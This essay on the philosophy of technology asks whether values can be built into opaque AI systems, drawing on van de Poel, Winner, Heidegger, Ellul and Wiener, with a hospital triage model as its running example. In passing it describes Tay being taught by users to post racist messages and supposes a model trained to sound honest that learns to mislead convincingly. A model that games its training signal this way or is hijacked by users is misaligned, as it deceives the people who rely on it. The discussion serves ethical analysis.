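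Winner thought a technology could be political even if nobody intended it to be. Stairs, buses and plumbing shut many disabled people out of public life because designers had neglected their needs. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost over $50,000 and was economical only on very large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the end of the 1970s. Nobody seems to have planned this, but Winner said the harvester embodied the social order that favoured large growers.

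### Does the value lie in the thing?

Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, denies that artefacts carry values. On his view, only people have values, which move them to act. Someone who examines one of the Long Island bridges will find only stone and steel of a certain height. Any prejudice behind the design belonged to Moses. Heyndels notes that philosophers rarely give explicit defences of the neutrality of technology and names Pitt as a clear exception, but adds that their rarity doesn't count against the position.

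Pitt is right that values are not among a bridge's materials, just as security is not among a lock's parts. But calling a lock secure still makes a testable claim, that its design makes a certain result likely when people use it. Calling McCormick's machines hostile to the union could have a similar meaning. All the hostility came from McCormick, but his choice of machine mattered because one that only skilled men could run would not have served his purpose.

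### Designed for a value and conducive to it

In 2014 the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes made this idea precise. They start from the view that something is valuable if there are good reasons to favour it, whether or not anybody does. For a thing to *embody* a value, those reasons must come from the thing itself. If a woman promises to look after a friend's vase, her reason to protect it comes from the promise and would be the same if the vase were worthless.

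An artefact *x* embodies a value *V* if it meets two conditions:

1. Design: people designed *x* for *V*.
2. Effect: using *x* is conducive to *V*.

The two must also be connected, in that using *x* is conducive to *V* because people designed it for *V*.

A sea dike embodies safety because engineers design it to prevent floods and it does so as a result. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because its makers designed it to cut bread. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, because it doesn't improve people's health, though its makers meant it to. The effect must also result from the design, which is why the facts about Long Island matter. Even if Moses designed his bridges to exclude people and few poor families reached the beach, the bridges didn't embody exclusion if the ban on buses would have had the same result without them.

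Van de Poel distinguishes a design's embodied value from its intended value, which is what the designers aim at, and its realised value, which is what results in use. The embodied value is what the design itself supports when people use it properly. For example, a single crash doesn't show that a self-driving car's design is unsafe, because someone may have misused the car or the circumstances may have been very unusual.

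The distinction helps people decide what to fix. Suppose the hospital wants its model to protect the sickest patients. If the supplier chose a poor training label, the model doesn't embody the intended value and needs a new design. If the model is good but the nurses ignore the screen, the hospital should change how they use it. If patients who speak little English turn out to wait longer, which nobody had anticipated, the hospital has to add to the values it aims for.

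To build a value into a system, people need to aim at that value, get the result and have good grounds for thinking that the result came from what they did. Like tracking and tracing, these conditions don't require anyone to see inside the system, which is the main reason to think that people can build values into an opaque one.

Opacity makes the connection harder to establish, but testing can still provide evidence for it. The supplier could train one model with extra weight on pain and another without it, keep everything else the same and compare the queues they produce. If patients with kidney stones move up only in the first model's queue, the design choice probably explains the change, even if nobody has interpreted the model's parameters. However, this comparison covers only the cases people test.

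People can also put values into the arrangements around a model. Van de Poel treats an AI system as a combination of people, rules, ordinary equipment, "artificial agents" such as the ranking model, and coded norms that govern what those agents do. Because few such systems have a single designer, he allows that a whole system embodies a value if it tends to promote that value because of some parts that people designed for that purpose. For instance, the rule that sends every child straight to a nurse builds some safety into the hospital's system, whatever the model has learned.

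### Harm that nobody intended

A recommender system, which picks posts or videos for each user, is a difficult case for the account. Its designers want to please customers, but it systematically shows people opinions they already share, which helps falsehoods survive. Since nobody designed it to do this, the account implies that the system doesn't embody untruth or disrespect. That seems wrong to many people, and the tomato harvester raises the same problem.

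Dropping the design condition would solve this problem, but it would also mean that the bread knife embodies killing and that every artefact embodies the results of every possible misuse. Van de Poel keeps the condition and points out that design continues after a product's release. Once a harm occurs systematically, the designers have a duty to correct it. If they don't, he would rather say that the system *fails to embody* truth or respect than that it embodies their opposites.

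This seems fair to a firm that has just discovered the problem. But if its staff measure the effect, find that it keeps people watching and decide to leave it alone, saying that the system merely lacks a virtue is too kind. Van de Poel's own account allows a harsher judgement. He accepts that people can redesign a thing by adopting a new plan for its use, even without physically changing it, and that a side effect can become an embodied value once people come to intend it. He mainly has good side effects in mind, but a firm that keeps a harmful one because it is profitable has arguably redesigned the system in the same way.

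### Systems that change after people design them

Unlike a dike, many AI systems adapt to what happens around them. This can help preserve a value when conditions change, but can also undermine that value. Van de Poel says that an AI system *disembodies* a value if it originally embodied it but adapts so that the system is no longer conducive to the value under normal circumstances.

Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, within a day after a group of users taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages. If Microsoft had designed Tay to be friendly and it was friendly at first, it stopped embodying that value within a few hours. The hospital's model could lose a value more slowly. If the supplier retrains the model each month on recent records, and nurses have started to examine high-ranked patients more thoroughly, the records will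 contain more findings about those patients. The model may then learn to rank similar people even higher and lose some of its original fairness.

A fixed model raises a different difficulty, because the definition doesn't settle whether it still embodies a value when circumstances change. Suppose a new illness spreads and the model, whose weights haven't changed, misses it. By the definition, the model hasn't disembodied anything, because it hasn't adapted. One could say that it still embodies safety for the old mix of patients, or that "normal circumstances" have changed and it no longer embodies safety at all. The hospital would need a new model in either case.

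Van de Poel also thinks the way a system acquires its behaviour matters. If designers build a system to follow an ethical theory or a list of values, it will typically embody some values from the outset. A system that learns "bottom-up", from its environment, starts with none and may pick up bad values as easily as good ones. Even if it behaves well, at first nobody has designed it for the values it appears to show.

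One proposed remedy is to make AI systems able to reason about morality, so that they keep their own development within limits. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that this could backfire. More careful design prevents some unintended consequences, but others come from things nobody could have known, or from events and choices not yet determined when the designers finish. Moral reasoning would remove neither cause, and the added complexity would make the system more likely to surprise people.

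He proposes instead that people adopt "meta-values" for how a system changes over time, such as transparency, accountability and reversibility. For example, a hospital could keep earlier versions of its model and go back to one if the current version gets worse. This is sensible advice, and it doesn't require understanding the model's weights. But somebody has to notice the decline, and restoring an earlier version doesn't help a patient who has already been harmed.

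### A written statement of values

Some developers write down the values they want a language model to have and then use that text to train it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model answers a prompt, critiques its answer using a written principle, and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revisions. Later the model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and the developers use its choices to train it further.

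A language model first learns from an enormous quantity of text that people wrote for other purposes. On van de Poel's account, the model embodies no values at that stage because it is learning from the bottom up, even though the text expresses many values. Writing a statement of values and training the model on it, however, is an act of design. It also leaves much better evidence of the designers' intentions than most artefacts do, because anyone can read the statement once it is published. Historians still argue about what Robert Moses wanted from the evidence of two interviews.

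But the statement shows only what the developers intended. A model might recite the passage on honesty when asked and still mislead people about their tax returns. It would then resemble the badly designed pacemaker. Another model might be honest only because honest writing was common in the text it was first trained on. It would meet the effect condition, but not because of the statement, and training a copy without the statement might reveal this. The statement might also push a model toward a neighbouring value. If the training rewards answers that *look* honest, the model may learn to give convincing answers, which is worse than learning nothing.

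Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, distinguish systems that learn values implicitly, as patterns in data, from systems in which people represent values explicitly, for instance as a formula or a set of logical rules. A language model trained on a written statement of values has features of both. The developers state the values explicitly in ordinary language, but training turns them into changes in billions of weights, and no part of the finished model corresponds to the statement line by line. Which of those weights relate to honesty, if any do, is a question for research.

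Van de Poel's idea of proper use is also hard to apply to language models. A pacemaker has one proper use, which its manual describes. People use a language model to write poems, check contracts and talk about a death in the family, often in ways no developer foresaw. If all of this counts as proper use, the model has to behave well in more situations than anyone can list. But a developer who defines proper use narrowly can dismiss almost any failure as misuse. A reasonable standard would include whatever uses the developer encourages or knows to be common, but van de Poel's account doesn't set this standard.

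### When the designer is a machine

Suppose the supplier asks an AI system to design the hospital's next ranking model. The system chooses the architecture, selects the data and writes the training code, and the result works well. Van de Poel holds that artificial agents can embody values, because people design them, but cannot embed values in anything else, because they have no intentions. People can embed values in things, but he considers it a category mistake to say that people embody values, since nobody designed them.

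If this is right, a system that an AI designed without any human direction would embody no values, however well it treated people. If a human team produced a model with the same weights, that model would embody fairness. This result is odd if one wants to know which model is safe to use. It is less odd if embodying a value depends partly on a thing's history, just as being a forgery depends on who made the thing and why.

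People usually give an AI system some direction, and they can build a value into what it designs as long as its work preserves that value. If the supplier tells the AI system to design a model that doesn't disadvantage people who arrive by car, and the model avoids this because of the instruction, then people designed the model for fairness using a complicated tool. In the same way, an architect who uses software to calculate the thickness of a beam has still designed the building for safety.

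The risk grows if each generation of machines designs the next. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving a value, and the failures were independent, the value's chance of surviving ten steps would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A sound instruction at the start might therefore not be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, and a good check after each step would improve them a lot.

An AI designer might also add a useful feature that nobody requested, such as an alert for children who have waited more than an hour. If the hospital discovers the alert, approves of it and keeps it, people have adopted it as part of the design, and it can come to embody care for children. If nobody notices the alert, the children still benefit, but on van de Poel's account the alert only realises that value and does not embody it.

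The account depends heavily on the claim that machines have no intentions. If an intention requires consciousness or moral understanding, as van de Poel seems to assume, the claim is plausible, though hard to prove. If an intention requires only an internal goal that guides what a system does, some AI agents arguably have intentions already.

A system's purpose could also be defined without reference to anyone's intentions. Biologists say that the heart is *for* pumping blood, although nobody planned it, because hearts exist in their present form as a result of pumping blood well. By analogy, a learned system would be for whatever effects led the training process to keep it as it is. This avoids the puzzle about machine designers and may describe such systems accurately, but it no longer connects their values to anything people chose. A ranking model trained on past admissions to intensive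 care would be for agreeing with the doctors who made those decisions, and a recommender might be for keeping people watching, whatever their makers hoped.

### Values without designers

Michael Klenk argues that an artefact has value because of its *affordances*, regardless of what its designer intended. Affordances are the actions that an artefact makes possible or more likely for somebody in a given setting. A knife, for example, has value because its handle makes it easy to grip, which makes it easier to chop vegetables in a kitchen.

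Heavy self-closing doors are an example. Joerges recounts that the sociologist Bruno Latour described them as discriminating against small children, old people and anyone carrying parcels, though nobody had to intend this. Klenk's approach also applies easily to the recommender, which makes people more likely to meet only opinions they share. A model designed by an AI raises no special problem either, because one can ask what the model leads nurses and patients to do without asking who made it.

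Van de Poel's objection about the bread knife still has some force, because a knife also makes stabbing easier. Klenk can reply that affordances depend on the setting, and that in an ordinary kitchen people have far more reason to slice bread than to stab. But then the same knife embodies different values in a kitchen and in a prison. Critics also conclude that affordances aren't in the artefact, because they depend as much on the user. For example, a fencing champion and a professor may see quite different possibilities in the same table.

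Klenk's account seems more useful than van de Poel's for someone deciding whether to install a system, because it focuses on what will probably happen. It is less useful for judging the people who built the system. Two firms might sell hospitals models that have identical affordances and exclude poor patients, but if one firm intended the exclusion and the other caused it through an oversight, the first behaved worse.

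### Values that change along with technology

Many scholars in science and technology studies, among them Sheila Jasanoff, hold that technology and society shape each other, a process they call co-production. From this perspective, people constantly reinterpret their values and attribute them to machines for many reasons. "Embedding" a value is therefore a misleading metaphor, because it implies that fairness is a fixed item that an engineer can insert into code.

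The metaphor of building values into a system can hide how the system produces unequal results, as a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker shows. They examined an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering that was meant to be neutral between men and women, yet fewer women than men saw it on a social network. The network sold advertising space by auction, and advertisers bid more to reach young women because they are valuable customers, which raised the cost of showing them any advertisement. The system showed the job advertisement more often to men because it was designed to keep costs down, so a programmer who searched the code for prejudice against women might have found none.

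The example shows that unfairness can arise from code, prices and customers' habits together. Values and design are still connected, because the network could have changed its code to show job advertisements equally to men and women, whatever the price. Van de Poel also includes people and rules in what he calls an AI system, so part of the disagreement is about what it means for a value to be "in" a system.

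People disagree more deeply about whether values stay the same. Respect for persons has long been important, but people began to think only in the 1970s that it required doctors to get patients' informed consent before using them in experiments. New technology can prompt similar changes. A system built for today's idea of privacy may embody an idea that people later consider inadequate. Tzeng and Dignum therefore want AI systems to adapt as values change.

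This advice is hard to reconcile with the danger of disembodied values. A system that cannot change may preserve an outdated value, while one that adapts freely may lose a value that people still hold. Nobody can easily tell these problems apart by inspecting an opaque model. Somebody has to decide whether a change is moral progress or drift, and it would be unwise to leave that decision to the system that is changing.

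### Do people still shape what a machine learns?

The argument so far assumes that human design choices substantially affect what a learned system does. Humphreys gives a reason to doubt this, at least in science. People choose the architecture of a neural network, but the computer constructs the details of its internal representations, which may mean nothing even to experts.

In the past, scientists could translate what an instrument did into the terms of their own field and judge it by their own standards. Humphreys thinks neural networks can make this impossible. A psychiatrist studying brain scans might choose to measure cortical thickness, which other psychiatrists understand. A network can instead construct its own features, each typically spread over many units that also contribute to other features. If nobody can translate the result, science will include a point of view that isn't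 human, and people will no longer be at its centre.

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Emanuele Ratti argues that Humphreys overstates the loss, because how much opacity matters depends on what scientists want to do. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops need to know which molecules act on which others, and they can't learn this from a large model with thousands of interacting features. But if they want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements and judge the result by the standards of their field, without translating the model's representations.

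Ratti also objects that Humphreys mistakes a part of the system for the whole. People define the problem, collect and clean the data, and decide what counts as success. They have to make vague standards precise, since a "representative" dataset could reflect the population's ages, its ethnic groups or the hospitals it uses. They also have to choose between conflicting standards. Including records from a poor district may make a dataset more representative but lower its quality, because those records may have many gaps.

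The measurement of accuracy shows how much such choices can matter. Suppose the hospital wants a model to flag patients in danger. *Precision*, P, is the share of flagged patients who really are in danger, and *recall*, R, is the share of patients in danger whom the model flags. A common measure combines the two:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

In the F-score, β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1, a model with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 scores 0.72, as does a second model with precision 0.6 and recall 0.9. With β = 2 the second model scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.64, and with β = ½ the first scores higher by the same margin. If a hospital uses this score to choose between them, someone has to decide how bad it is to miss a dying patient compared with raising a false alarm. That decision determines which model the hospital uses, and people can make it without understanding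 either model's representations.

Ratti thinks machines also influence the people who use them. Machine learning models are good at prediction but poor at supplying explanations, so biologists who adopt them tend to pursue prediction, even if their field used to value explanation. He calls this the "normativity" of machine learning. Scientists can set the standards for their models, but the models make some standards much easier to apply than others.

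### From scientific standards to moral values

Ratti is writing about cognitive values, such as accuracy, representativeness and the efficient use of computing power, and he doesn't claim to have shown the same for moral values. But part of his reply clearly applies to them too. The choice of β is moral as well as technical, because it trades one group of patients' safety against another group's waiting time. The choice of training label is also a moral one. People who say that "the algorithm decided" are usually ignoring how much several people decided beforehand.

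His argument about goals carries over less well. Biologists can check a classification of tumours against laboratory measurements that don't depend on the model. The hospital has no comparable measurement of whether a queue is fair. It can count deaths and waiting times, but more data won't settle people's disagreements about how to weigh them. Moral judgement also often concerns the reasons for a decision. A biologist may accept a correct classification that nobody can explain, but the mother who asks why her son has to wait wants a reason, even if the model ranked him correctly.

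Shaping a system is also different from giving it a value. Ratti shows that human choices affect what a model becomes. For a model to have a value, Van de Poel and Kroes also require that it actually promotes the value and does so because of those choices. A team can choose its data and standards carefully and still produce a model that relies on an accidental clue, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. Ratti himself cites such errors as hard to anticipate. His reply to Humphreys therefore gives stronger support to the claim that people remain responsible for much of what an opaque system does than to the claim that the system will promote their values.

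The pressure that Ratti describes in science probably has a moral counterpart. A supplier can train a model to reduce deaths within two days because hospitals record deaths, but it cannot easily train one to spare people humiliation in a crowded waiting room, which nobody records. A hospital that relies on the model may gradually come to treat measurable values as the ones that matter, without anybody deciding that the others matter less.

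## The view that technology develops beyond human direction

If a hospital slowly comes to value whatever its model can measure, its purpose has changed without anybody deciding to change it. Several twentieth-century thinkers believed that this happens to whole societies. They claimed that people can direct each device and still have no say in how all the devices together change their society. They weren't mainly worried about faulty machines, and most of them would have expected the ranking model to work well. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner, who made the Long Island bridges famous, examines the idea at length and wants people to ask *what* governs a technological society as well as who does.

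### Rivers, foresters and patients as stock

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger argues that modern technology is a way of "revealing" in which everything appears as a supply. On his account, a thing already appears to people as a certain kind of thing before they decide what to do with it. He accepts the ordinary view that technology is a means people use for their own ends, even in the case of a power station, but thinks it misses this distinctive feature of modern technology.

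Heidegger contrasts an old wooden bridge over the Rhine with a hydroelectric plant. The bridge joined the banks and left the river as it was. The plant makes the river a supplier of water pressure, which drives turbines that feed a grid. Even as part of the landscape, he argues, the Rhine is now also something the holiday industry keeps available for tour groups. He calls such things *standing-reserve*, meaning stock that waits on call for some further use. An airliner on a runway is standing-reserve because it is there only to guarantee transport. He calls this whole way of revealing things *Enframing*.

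Heidegger argues that people can become stock too. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works to supply cellulose for paper. The paper goes to newspapers, which supply public opinion on demand. Heidegger also mentions the phrase "human resources" and talk of the supply of patients for a clinic. He would have recognised the same thing in the emergency department's screen, which shows a frightened man as a score and a nurse as a unit of capacity.

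Heidegger thinks that trying to get technology back under control, though a natural response, is part of the problem, because to master technology is to treat it as one more thing to arrange, secure and keep on call. For example, a manager who worried that the queue was dehumanising might ask the supplier for a dignity score, adding a second score for each patient. In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1962) adds that technology still looks like a means under human control, which hides how far people have come to serve it.

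On this account everyone, including engineers and owners, loses the ability to encounter things in any other way, such as the way Hölderlin encountered the Rhine in his hymn. No person or group decided that this should happen. Yet Heidegger denies that Enframing is a fate that compels people. He rejects both pushing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the devil's work, and he says that people gain some freedom when they notice how things have come to appear to them. He places some hope in art, which the Greeks called *techne*, the same word they used for craft.

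The contrast with older technology is less sharp than Heidegger suggests. He says that a windmill differs from a power station because it doesn't store energy, but medieval millers dammed streams and kept the water in ponds until they needed it. Heidegger could reply that the miller's attitude matters more than whether he stores water, but then an engineer might also run a power station with a different attitude. The claim that people treat things as stock is also hard to test, because counting how often they do so could itself be seen as an example of it. Heidegger describes very well how institutions talk about people, but he does little to explain why some talk this way more than others.

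### The search for the most efficient means

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a similar argument in terms of social habits. In *The Technological Society*, also from 1954, he used "technique" for all the methods, in any field, that people have rationally developed to be as efficient as possible. The term covers management, advertising and coaching for exams as well as machines.

Winner explains how Ellul thinks technique comes to grow by itself. People begin with an end, such as health or happiness, assume that everyone knows what it is, and stop discussing it. They look for the best way to achieve it and develop ways to measure which method is best. Once the measurements are reliable, there seems to be nothing left to decide, because nobody has a reason to prefer a less efficient method. Ellul concludes that a person has become "a device for recording effects and results", and that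 a machine could make the same choice.

Each method also creates a need for others. Surprises are costly for a factory with expensive machinery, so its owners need forecasts. Forecasts work better if customers are predictable, so the firm advertises to create the wants it has planned to satisfy. Nobody has to intend the whole sequence. In Ellul's view, a long series of choices that each looked sensible leaves citizens and managers alike without the power to choose their goals.

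But efficiency is a ratio of output to input, and somebody has to decide what counts as output, just as somebody has to choose β in the F-score.

Ellul's best answer is that methods of measurement tend to settle the matter before anyone raises it. Winner gives the example of American schools in the 1970s, where pupils spent much of their last year practising for multiple-choice tests. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had told them that schools wouldn't value writing unless the tests required it. But the example also shows the limits of the argument. The College Board added an essay to its main test in 2005 and dropped it in 2021, and particular people made both decisions and could have decided otherwise.

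Ellul often writes as if technique had a will of its own. Winner doesn't take this literally. He treats it as a way of talking about systems so complicated that people can no longer understand them, and he looks for more ordinary mechanisms.

### Reverse adaptation

The most useful of these mechanisms is *reverse adaptation*, Winner's term for people adjusting their ends to fit the means they have. Individuals may do this with speed, for example. It is a sensible aim for an assembly line, but people come to want it in reading too, where going slowly may be the point.

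Large organisations do this on a bigger scale. When a large technical organisation has achieved its purpose, its staff usually look for a new one that suits their equipment and skills. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, new aircraft and missions to the planets. Winner thought the underlying argument for each was that the country shouldn't break up such a team. Organisations can also control their markets, influence the agencies that regulate them, and advertise to create needs. Winner accepts that people really feel these needs, but he objects that the needs are no longer independent of the system that satisfies them, so they can't serve as a check on it.

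Reverse adaptation is easier to believe than Ellul's account, because it relies only on people having jobs, skills and money at stake. It is also easier to test. Winner lists the American supersonic airliner among projects of this kind, but Congress stopped funding it in 1971, six years before his book came out. So reverse adaptation looks like a strong pressure that people can sometimes resist.

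### Making more than people can imagine

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who fled the Nazis, published his main work in German in 1956. Public Discourse (2026) reviewed an English translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Anders held that people can make far more than they can imagine or feel. He called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave people fire. In a passage quoted in Dawsey (2026), he says that people can build hydrogen bombs but cannot picture the consequences, and can kill hundreds of thousands but cannot mourn them.

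The gap can persist even when the people involved know the number of dead. According to Compact, Anders was fascinated by Claude Eatherly, an American airman who took part in the Hiroshima mission as calmly as in any other task. People understand what it means to kill one person in cold blood, but when the number is a hundred thousand, the mind freezes and falls back on calculation. Eatherly later suffered from guilt, and he and Anders corresponded for years.

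Anders's idea raises a difficulty for the tracing condition. A medical director might meet the condition because she knows that the ranking model will contribute to about four deaths a year and that she will have to answer for them. But if she thinks of those deaths only as a number, Anders would say that she still isn't in a position to take responsibility.

She may not need the feeling. Public health officials act well on numbers that nobody can picture, and vivid feelings often lead people to help one child on television and ignore thousands elsewhere. People can also stretch their imaginations, as Anders wanted them to. Fear of radioactive fallout in children's milk helped persuade the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963. As *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* points out, Anders used exaggeration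 as a deliberate method, so it may be fairer to read him as giving a warning than as stating a law.

### Drift

Winner's most persuasive evidence is the adoption of the snowmobile in the 1960s by the Skolt Lapps (now usually called Skolt Sámi), reindeer herders in northern Finland whom the anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied. A schoolteacher had brought the first machine to the area for fishing trips, and herders saw that it would let them do the yearly round-up in a single operation. They gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals close together, and the tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, perhaps because the mechanised round-ups put pregnant animals under strain. Families sold reindeer to pay for machines and fuel, many stopped herding, and a highly equal society soon became clearly unequal.

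The Skolts had good reasons to adopt the snowmobile, but they didn't choose everything that followed from it. Winner calls this *technological drift*, in which many innovations, each adopted for narrow purposes, interact in ways that nobody foresaw and that few institutions can regulate. He acknowledges that unforeseen consequences are nothing new and quotes a warning about them by Solon of Athens. But change is now faster, and there are more connections between innovations.

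Drift causes a particular problem for democracy because the people who will come out worst don't yet know it, and so they lose their say. In the usual theory of interest groups, people know what is in their interest and organise to defend it. But the families who lost their herds had no reason to organise against the snowmobile until it had ruined them. By then they could ask for compensation but could hardly prevent the change.

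The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that a society could manage without anyone understanding the whole. He argued that if officials change policies in small steps and each important interest has an agency looking after it, bargaining between these agencies will usually produce tolerable results. Winner replies that sensible small steps can add up to a bad result, as they have in many cities. He also describes the American bombing of North Vietnam in 1966, when analysts carefully counted the bridges and railway tracks destroyed but nobody systematically connected these figures to whether the North could keep fighting. When outside experts finally examined the question, they found that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South at the existing level. They recommended a barrier of sensors and weapons that would need constant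 improvement.

The bombing seems a weaker case of drift than the snowmobile. Identifiable officials ordered it, and a review found the failure within months of starting. But there was no routine way to check whether the bombing still served its purpose.

### Machines that act before people understand them

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, reached a similar worry through engineering. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues against the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. He accepts that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but warns that they may do so long after it has acted, when their criticism comes too late to matter.

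An off switch doesn't solve this, because the operator also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his limbs. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend. When people can't intervene effectively, Wiener says, they had better be sure that the machine has the purpose they "really desire" and not a colourful imitation of it. In a 1964 passage that The Marginalian (2019) quotes, he extended the worry to moral decisions, for which people would have to ask a machine the right questions in advance.

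Wiener argues that designers and operators lose the chance to correct their mistakes in time, because the machine is fast and has learned steps they don't understand. His argument is narrower than Heidegger's or Ellul's, and I think ordinary engineering experience supports it better. It also suggests remedies, such as slowing the machine down or limiting what it can do before someone checks.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, feared that people were ceasing to understand even programs they had written line by line. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* records that he was shocked when people wanted private conversations with it and therapists suggested automating therapy.

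Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) describes how a large program becomes incomprehensible. Teams write it over many years, patch it when something goes wrong, and move on to other jobs. By the time an organisation depends on the program, nobody understands the whole. People then hesitate to change any part in case they break the rest, so rules that nobody can explain or defend stay in force. Ordinary staff turnover and routine maintenance thus leave the organisation unable to revise its own rules.

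Weizenbaum concluded that people should keep some decisions away from computers. University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among his examples. But people can sometimes repair incomprehensible programs. In the late 1990s firms and governments went through huge quantities of old code to fix the way it stored dates, and most essential systems kept working in January 2000. The work was very expensive and had a deadline that nobody could postpone. Without such a deadline, an organisation can easily put off this kind of work for decades.

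### Taking systems apart to understand them

Winner proposes disconnecting technologies for a while to learn what they do. He calls this "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who smashed machines, though he doesn't want anyone to smash anything or put lives at risk. A group might agree to give up television or cars for a time and observe which needs and discomforts appear. An institution might unplug part of its equipment and study the resulting confusion. People could also decline to repair a failing system and look for something different. In *Epistemological Luddism*, Nordmann traces the idea to the political and artistic modernism of the twentieth century.

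The hospital couldn't responsibly switch off its model on a crowded night, but it could let experienced nurses rank patients on one quiet shift a week while the model ran unseen in the background, then compare the two lists. The staff would learn what the model contributes and whether they can still do without it. A short trial may mislead them, since people do badly at first without any tool they are used to. Even so, it would be useful to find out if the hospital couldn't manage even one quiet shift without the model.

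The proposal doesn't fit well with the more pessimistic parts of Winner's book, because people who can unplug a system, study it and decide whether to restore it haven't entirely lost control of it.

### People who changed the design

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who studied under the critical theorist Herbert Marcuse, agrees that technology often serves those who already have power but denies that this is part of its nature. One of his examples is the American steamboat. Exploding boilers killed or injured thousands of people over decades, while owners resisted safety rules as costly interference. Congress imposed effective standards in 1852, and safer construction eventually became part of what engineers meant by a boiler. This is a good reply to Ellul, because engineers could compare boilers for efficiency only after someone had decided how safe a boiler had to be.

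Feenberg thinks that users can also democratise technology from below. The French telephone service handed out Minitel terminals in the 1980s mainly to give people access to information, but users began sending messages to one another with them. Patients have much less opportunity to repurpose a ranking model they never see. The steamboat passengers also waited more than thirty years for effective rules, which came too late to protect people on the early boats.

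The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek objects to treating technology as a single general phenomenon and prefers to study particular technologies. An ultrasound scan, for example, presents a fetus as a possible patient and makes its parents responsible for a decision that earlier parents never faced. The scan shapes their choice without making it for them. Since nobody can escape all such influences, Verbeek thinks freedom consists in working out how to live with them. This seems right for an individual couple, but it is less helpful for understanding drift, in which nearly everyone comes to have scans and a couple who refuse one begin to look negligent.

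Historians and sociologists have found many groups that fought over designs. Early bicycles with a high front wheel suited athletic young men, but women and older riders found them dangerous, and their needs helped the low-wheeled bicycle replace them. In the early twentieth century, some American farmers dug ditches across roads to stop motorists. Later, farmers jacked up their own cars and used the engines to run washing machines and saws. In such cases, people whom the first makers hadn't considered greatly influenced the final design and its uses.

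Winner later welcomed research of this kind but warned against studying only a machine's social origins. If those origins explained everything important about the machine, the machine itself wouldn't matter. Farmers could argue about cars in 1905, but refusing to own one became much harder once shops and schools had moved to places reachable only by car.

### Telling drift from choice

Both sides can explain almost any single story after the event, so it helps to know what evidence would count against each. If people chose an outcome, records should show that somebody foresaw its main effects, had a workable alternative and could have stopped it. If the outcome came about through drift, records should show people deciding about something narrower, as the Skolts did. If it was reverse adaptation, records should show that people stated the purpose after they had built the equipment, and replaced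 that purpose when they found another use for the equipment.

People's statements about their own freedom are weaker evidence. On 1 August 1914, after Germany had begun to mobilise, the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France out of the war. He asked to send the army east instead of west, but his chief of staff told him it was impossible. Winner describes a mobilisation plan that needed some 280 trains to move just one of forty army corps. After the war, the general in charge of the railways published a detailed argument that they could have made the change. The people running the mobilisation may have had more freedom to alter it than they believed.

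Believing that technology develops beyond human direction can make it true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that it matters when influential people believe that technology drives history, even if it doesn't. But the belief may also be accurate for any one person. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage in which Wiener says that he and his colleagues didn't even have the choice of suppressing their new techniques, because if one scientist refused to take part, others would carry on the work.

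Comparing communities that adopt the same device under different rules is probably the best test of this view. If they end up living in the same way, the device has most of the influence, but if their lives differ, the rules matter. Many Old Order Amish communities in the United States decided that telephones in the home would weaken face-to-face visiting, so they allowed shared ones in small huts outside instead. This let them use telephones while avoiding much of that effect. They could do so because they discuss new devices before adopting them and members generally keep to the decision, which is true of few hospitals and hardly any countries.

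## The view that people lose knowledge and meaning when they stop making things

Several philosophers think that making things is a source of understanding, freedom and worth. They argue that a community could therefore lose something by relying on machines, even if it chose them all as carefully as the Amish chose their telephones and every machine worked perfectly. For example, even if the hospital's model put every patient in the right order, the nurse might be worse off in some ways than when she ranked them herself.

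### Maker's knowledge

Maker's knowledge is the understanding a person has of a thing because they made it. The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico gave the idea its best-known form in 1710, when he wrote that the true and the made are interchangeable. He thought people can prove theorems about triangles because they construct triangles from definitions they chose, and that they know nature less well because God made it. In his *New Science* of 1725 he added that people can understand laws and customs, since people made those too.

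A carpenter knows why her table has thick legs, which joint is weak and what she tried first. Someone who bought the table could learn only some of this by taking it apart. But people don't always understand what they make. Bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. People can also understand things they didn't make, as a good mechanic can understand an engine she had no part in designing. A more modest version of Vico's principle seems right, in which makers have special knowledge of the features they chose or worked out but have to investigate the rest like anybody else.

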